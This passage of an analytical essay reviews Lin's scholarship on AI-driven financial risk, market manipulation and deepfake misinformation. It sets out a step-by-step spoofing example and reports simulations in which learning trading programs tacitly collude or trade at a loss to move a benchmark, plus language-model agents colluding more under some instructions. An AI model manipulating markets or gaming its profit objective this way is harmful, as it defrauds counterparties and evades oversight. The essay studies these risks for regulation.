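Lin also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious failures should be expected from some complex technologies. In such systems, small faults combine in unforeseen ways, and the parts depend on each other so closely that there is little time to contain the damage. Lin used the theory in 2014 to explain why financial links are hard to break cleanly. By 2019 he was predicting more "normal financial accidents" as AI spread. His examples are technical failures that halted trading for hours at the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq.

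Those failures support the prediction that complex systems break down, but they provide little evidence about systemic risk, because the exchanges stopped and later reopened. The theory also complicates Lin's advice to install more brakes, since every brake is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In the Flash Crash, the pause steadied futures prices while share prices kept falling.

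Lin ends the 2019 article with recommendations in three areas. On cybersecurity, he says governments should give private firms incentives to improve their defences and cooperate, because a careless supplier can expose even a well-protected bank. He wants competition authorities to watch financial firms whose data gives them a lasting advantage, as they already watch Google and Amazon. Finally, he recommends protecting the social purpose of finance, which includes paying for homes, education and health care, and preserving equal access and transparency.

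Lin understates the case for his second recommendation. If one firm's data lets it drive out rivals, more of the industry will depend on that firm and use the same programs, which increases the risk from links. Competition policy is therefore also a way to limit systemic risk, though Lin treats the two separately. The third recommendation gives regulators little practical guidance. Lin expected AI to be an ally of people working in finance and "not their adversary", but in *Implications of Financial Artificial Intelligence* he was less optimistic and warned that many of them might not adapt successfully.

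### Too opaque to understand

By 2025 Lin had replaced "too fast to save" with "too fast to stop", the phrase he uses in Temple Law's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, a summary of his recent article. The new wording fits the Flash Crash better, since nobody had to rescue a firm that afternoon. He also adds a new risk, "too opaque to understand", in which nobody may be able to see why an AI system acted and therefore correct it. The summary should have kept a separate category for links, because speed and opacity alone don't explain why one firm's error would harm another.

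In 2019, Lin described many financial AI systems as "black boxes" when discussing cybersecurity. He later argued that opacity is a systemic risk in its own right. A machine given an objective may learn to reach it by legal or illegal means that people don't understand, which makes failures hard to predict, diagnose promptly or fix.

In the earlier illustration, a supervisor or an automatic limit on orders can switch off the faulty program without anyone understanding it. Finding the fault afterwards can be harder. An engineer can look for the faulty instruction in a program that people wrote line by line, but a program that learned its behaviour from data may have no single faulty instruction, and its records will list what it bought but not why. The fund then has to leave the program off or restart it without knowing whether the fault will return. Any other funds using the same model face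 the same choice.

Opacity can also do harm slowly. A bank whose lending model underestimates some borrowers' risk may not discover the mistake for years, and safeguards designed for fast trading would never be triggered. People can be opaque too, as the Société Générale trader was, but a hundred banks can use the same model at the same time.

Lin's remedies include human examinations and stress tests, in which regulators check how firms would cope with an imagined shock. He wants the tests to include failures involving AI, and he wants regulators to use AI to help run them. Stress tests are a sensible answer to opacity, because a regulator can observe how a program responds to a shock without knowing how it reaches its decisions. But testing one firm at a time would miss the danger of similar programs all selling together. Regulators would need to run many firms' programs against the same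 falling market and let them react to each other.

### Reception by regulators

Early coverage mostly described the work. The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of Cyborg Finance* summarised the 2014 article and its recommendations without criticising them.

The most prominent official to mention Lin was J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, in a lecture at Harvard Law School. As Temple Law quotes him, Giancarlo said that machines were increasingly taking the leading role from people, and he credited Lin with naming the result "cyborg finance". The lecture had a much wider subject. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *CFTC Commissioner Giancarlo Discusses 6 Mega-Trends Facing Financial Markets*, he called for resilience to cyber attacks and good practice in new trading technology, but also for fewer badly designed rules and an answer to the distortions caused by central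 banks.

In 2021, several US bank regulators asked the public for comments on how financial institutions use AI. Von Struensee (2021), a private commenter with degrees in law and public health, sent them a summary of the four risks and three recommendations in Lin's 2019 article, with the whole article attached. Anyone could respond to the request, so the filing doesn't show that the agencies read Lin's article or agreed with it.

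Neither Giancarlo's lecture nor this filing shows that a regulator based a rule on Lin's work. The SEC approved its first trading pauses for individual stocks in June 2010, almost three years before *The New Investor* appeared.

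## Market manipulation and AI-made misinformation

Market manipulation means misleading investors by artificially affecting the price or trading of an investment. Traders in eighteenth-century Amsterdam, for example, spread false rumours in coffeehouses to push up share prices, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*. Lin has written one major article on what fast trading systems added to manipulation and a later one on what AI adds.

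### Old and new methods

In *The New Market Manipulation* (2017), Lin starts with the traditional methods:

- **Cornering:** a trader buys so much of an asset that anyone who needs it must pay the trader's price.
- **Front running:** a broker who knows that a client is about to place a large order trades first for his own benefit.
- **Wash trading:** a trader sells to himself to make an investment look busy.
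- **Pump and dump:** a promoter talks up a share he already owns, then sells it to the people he has persuaded.
- **Benchmark distortion:** traders push a reference price up or down because other contracts depend on it.

Lin calls the newer methods "cybernetic market manipulation". In pinging, a program sends and cancels large numbers of orders to expose the trades other programs are set to make. In electronic front running, a trader uses a faster connection to trade ahead of someone else's order. Mass misinformation means putting false data, news or company filings into the market. In spoofing, a trader places orders she means to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand.

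A spoofing trade might go as follows, with invented prices. Buyers are bidding $20.00 for a share, and sellers are asking $20.04.

1. The spoofer places a genuine order to buy 10,000 shares at $19.98.
2. She then offers 200,000 shares at $20.06, slightly too high for anyone to accept.
3. Other programs detect the large offer, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. One of them sells her 10,000 shares at $19.98.
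4. She cancels the false offer less than a second after making it, and the price recovers.
5. She reverses the trick with false orders to buy, and sells her shares at $20.06.

She has made eight cents a share, or $800. A program that did this 200 times a day would make $160,000. Lin argues that human traders are too slow to profit from such schemes, and his argument is convincing for spoofing and pinging.

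Honest traders also cancel orders often, so the false offer looks like any other. It is illegal because of the trader's purpose, since US commodities law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. In the best-known case, which concerns the Flash Crash, prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing, wire fraud and commodities fraud (Yadav, 2020). They charged him in 2015, five years after the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

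The legal status of pinging is less clear. Scopino (2015) argues that some high-speed pinging violates at least four provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act, but complains that many critics of the practice assume it is legal. Lin takes a side in that dispute by listing pinging as manipulation.

Mass misinformation fits the "cybernetic" label less well, because a false story can also deceive slow human readers. Lin's opening example is a 2015 prosecution of three men accused of hacking American banks and businesses, spreading false market information and making more than $100 million. The prosecutor called the scheme "securities fraud on cyber steroids". The scheme was close to an ordinary pump and dump with a stolen customer list, and Lin accepts that people sometimes use new technology for old schemes.

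### Deepfakes, bots and hostile states

Lin's later article, *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, appeared in the *Ohio State Law Journal*. Its main claim is that convincing lies used to take skill or money, and AI tools now let people produce them with little of either. In the Temple Law summary, Lin predicts, "Anything that can be manipulated with AI will be manipulated with AI."

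Lin is most concerned about financial deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio, video or documents about a company or market. An investor might see a forged report of a company's success and buy its shares. Automated social media accounts, or bots, can spread the forgery, and anyone with a laptop or phone can run these accounts for free. Lin fears that investors will eventually stop trusting financial information and take their money out of the market. According to The Regulatory Review, other researchers found a 1,000% rise in deepfake misconduct between 2022 and 2023, but it is hard to tell how common the problem is without the starting number.

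Fake bad news may be more dangerous than the fake success in that example. WTOP's *Misinformation and the Stock Market* (2024) describes a study of European and US markets in which false negative stories briefly lowered share prices, while false positive or neutral stories had no clear effect. Larger firms were generally less affected. The most likely scheme is therefore a false negative story about a small company, spread by someone who has bet that its shares will fall.

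Lin also expects hostile states to use these tools to damage rival economies, raise money or hurt foreign leaders' political prospects. His earlier paper *Financial Weapons of War* (2016) divides financial weapons into "analog" ones, such as sanctions and banking restrictions, and cyber ones, such as altering data or flooding a bank's computers with traffic. In it he recommended incentives for better cybersecurity, tests of financial firms' technology, and war games that include banks and exchanges. AI-made misinformation is a cheap addition to the cyber weapons. It is also harder to trace than ordinary manipulation, because a government that only wants to cause panic doesn't need to trade, so investigators will find no suspicious profits.

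### The White House tweet and the Pentagon photograph

Two false reports, ten years apart, give some idea of how much AI adds to market misinformation. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House. Lin wrote in 2016 that the tweet "temporarily erased" $136 billion in market value as automated programs traded on it. The figure is plausible, since the companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $14 trillion at the time and the index fell by about 1%. Prices recovered within minutes.

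On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. The Regulatory Review's article on Lin puts the stock market losses at $500 billion, which is far too high. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) reported that the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%. The companies in the index were worth about $35 trillion in total, so the temporary loss was around $105 billion.

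The larger number appears in a tweet by The Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter, reproduced in PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023). The tweet claimed that the index had fallen 30 points and described a "$500 billion market cap swing". A 30-point fall would have been about 0.7%, or $250 billion, so the newsletter may have reached $500 billion by adding the fall and the rebound. A 0.3% fall is about 13 points.

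The recovery was just as quick as in 2013. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that a Twitter account shared the picture at 10:06 a.m. and that the market was down 0.26% by 10:10. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports that the index was back above its previous close at 10:11, while Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* describes a ten-minute dip. Anyone who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers, while investors who did nothing ended up about where they had started.

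Relative to the size of the market, the tweet without AI did about three times as much damage as the AI image. The difference probably comes from the source, since AI makes a picture cheaper to produce but doesn't by itself give it a trusted one. The hackers tweeted from a trusted news agency's account, whereas Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reports that the image spread through the Russian broadcaster RT and an account that falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News.

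*Deepfakes, financial stability, and EU regulation* (Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska, 2026) calls deepfakes a real threat to financial stability. Neither of these cases shows such a threat, since both markets recovered almost at once. But both lies were easy to disprove. Anyone in Arlington could see that the Pentagon was not on fire, and the local fire department soon confirmed it. A forged recording of a small company's chief executive admitting that its accounts were false could take days to refute, and few journalists would be checking.

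### When a program manipulates and nobody meant it to

Existing law covers a person who forges such a recording and bets against the shares, because that person intends to deceive. The hard part is finding the culprit. Lin also worries about trading programs that learn. He argues that securities law was written for people with "discernable bad intentions", while an opaque program may break the rules without a guilty mind. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, likewise writes that manipulation law has always rested on the assumption that someone intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten that assumption (Davis Polk, 2026).

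Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could reach a forbidden result without any intent to do so. The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built a simulated market with two trading programs that have access to an asset's value. Other simulated participants trade at random or respond only to the price, which a market maker sets.

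Trading programs can profit from colluding because each trade moves the price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a share trades at $100, both programs have information showing it is worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys four, the price rises to $108 and each program makes $16. If each buys only three, the price rises to $106 and each makes $18. But if one buys four while the other buys three, the first makes $20 and the other makes $15. Two competing programs would therefore buy four each, while a perfect cartel would buy three each.

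The programs had none of this information. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. At first it often acts at random, and later it nearly always picks the action with the best record. Each program received the last price, the asset's last value and its current value, then chose among 15 order sizes. The programs could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions, ending each one only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive periods.

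In a market with little random trading, the programs averaged about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the invented example, each program would make $17.50.

Dou and colleagues then forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It gained and its rival lost. In the next period both traded aggressively and lost money, because the programs had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers hid the last price, so that neither program could detect the other's behaviour, the collusion disappeared.

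In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs colluded for a different reason. When a large order lost heavily through bad luck, a program rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the order was usually profitable. Both programs became too cautious, which happened to benefit both. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms made prices less accurate and trading harder for everyone else.

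In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection to the word is fair, especially for the programs that were merely too cautious. But the harm is the same whatever it is called, and Lin's concern is precisely harm caused without intent.

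The study is a weaker test of Lin's claim about manipulation, because programs that hold back by buying three shares instead of four don't mislead anyone. Ma and Wong (2025) told NPR listeners in *Financial markets are being subjected to misinformation* that humans who did the same would be breaking the law. But competition law generally requires an agreement, which is why Dou and colleagues place this behaviour outside current enforcement.

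Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes a second simulation, in which programs traded in a market while also holding a contract tied to the market's average price. The researchers told them only to maximise profit. The programs learned to trade heavily at a loss, because this moved the average price and earned them more on the contract. A human who did this deliberately would probably be guilty of benchmark distortion. Two different training methods produced the same behaviour. Other traders in the market gained from the programs' losses, so they had no reason to report the trading, while the people on the other side of benchmark contracts lost money.

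Both experiments took place in simplified markets. The programs in the first needed at least 20 million periods to settle, which is more than three years of New York trading hours at one trade a second. Real programs can trade much faster or train in simulations, but real markets change while a program is learning. Newer systems may need less practice. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which agents built on language models were more likely to collude when sellers could talk to each other. This tendency varied between models and changed when the researchers gave instructions about oversight or urgency.

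### Penalties, index funds and stress tests

Lin's first remedy is to change the incentives of asset managers, brokerages and other financial intermediaries. The SEC and the Justice Department would seek higher penalties for misconduct involving AI and show leniency to firms that had tried to prevent it. His model is the culpability score in the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations. A company starts with five points, gains more for aggravating facts such as obstruction, and can lose three for an effective compliance programme. The score determines the range of multipliers applied to a base fine. With a base of $10 million, a company with five points would face a fine of $10 million to $20 million, and one with two points would face $4 million to $8 million.

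This gives a brokerage a good reason to check its programs, but the score only sets the penalty after someone has proved an offence. If the offence requires intent and nobody had it, there is no fine for the score to multiply. The remedy works better with duties that don't depend on intent, such as a broker's duty to supervise its own systems. It can also do little about an anonymous forger or a foreign intelligence service.

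Lin calls this approach "regulation by enforcement", meaning that officials set standards through individual cases and penalties instead of general rules made in advance. He values its flexibility, since legislators would otherwise have to reach a new agreement each time the technology changed. Critics reply that firms can't predict what will get them punished, and that two firms may receive very different penalties for the same violation. Lin answers that "clear, publicly disclosed guidance" should accompany the penalties.

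Guidance would help, but it would have to be specific to answer the critics' complaint, and the more specific it is, the more it resembles the general rules that Lin wanted to avoid. As a workable compromise, regulators could publish a short list of expected precautions, such as testing a program for spoofing before using it, and leave prosecutors to judge the rest. Rauterberg doubts that case-by-case regulation can keep up with the speed and scale of AI. In *Agentic AI And Securities Law* (2026), Hall treats the American experience with cryptocurrency as a warning for regulating AI agents. Crypto firms complained for years that the SEC was making policy by suing them.

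The second remedy is for ordinary investors to buy diversified funds and hold them for a long time. Lin gave the same advice in 2017 and admitted it wasn't new. It is sound advice for individuals, because someone who held an index fund throughout 22 May 2023 needed to do nothing. But it doesn't make manipulation rarer or prevent every loss. A fund that has to trade at a benchmark price can still pay too much if a program has moved the benchmark.

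Lin's third proposal is updated disclosure, along with the examinations and stress tests he also recommends for opaque systems. The Regulatory Review describes tests that would show how firms react to inaccurate data created by AI. A regulator could feed the Pentagon photograph to several firms' trading programs and see which ones sold before any reliable source confirmed the story. This is the most promising of the three remedies because testing can find a dangerous program before it does harm, without proof of intent. It also demands the most from regulators, who are short of money and, as Lin points out, often lose experienced staff to the firms they supervise.

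### Changing the law of manipulation

Rauterberg wants to change the offence itself. He discusses the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would in effect replace intent with carelessness as the test for liability. A person who deployed an AI system would be liable for its violations of securities law unless that person "took reasonable steps" to prevent them.

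Under Lin's scheme, precautions reduce the penalty, while under the bill they decide whether the firm is liable at all. In the case of the firm whose program learned to move a benchmark, a prosecutor today would have to prove that someone at the firm meant to manipulate the price, and the firm could truthfully say that it had told the program only to make a profit. Under the bill, the firm would have to explain why it hadn't watched for heavy, loss-making trades while it held a contract tied to the same price.

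The bill addresses the gap Lin identifies more directly than his own penalties do. It would also create some uncertainty, because courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable. Fletcher (2018), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, goes further and would judge open-market trades by whether they impede the market's efficiency and undermine its integrity. That test might cover even the programs that learned to hold back, but a trader could find it hard to know beforehand which trades would fail it. Lin's plan has the practical advantage that agencies could start on much of it without Congress.

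Congress did not pass Warner's bill before the term ended in January 2025. The SEC's most ambitious AI proposal, from 2023, addressed conflicts of interest at brokers and investment advisers rather than manipulation. One scholar objected that its definitions were too broad and that transparency and targeted enforcement would work better, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The basic law of manipulation appears unchanged in 2026. In April, Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) still analyzed AI trading under the 1934 Act's anti-fraud section and the wire fraud statute, and identified proof of intent as a central difficulty.
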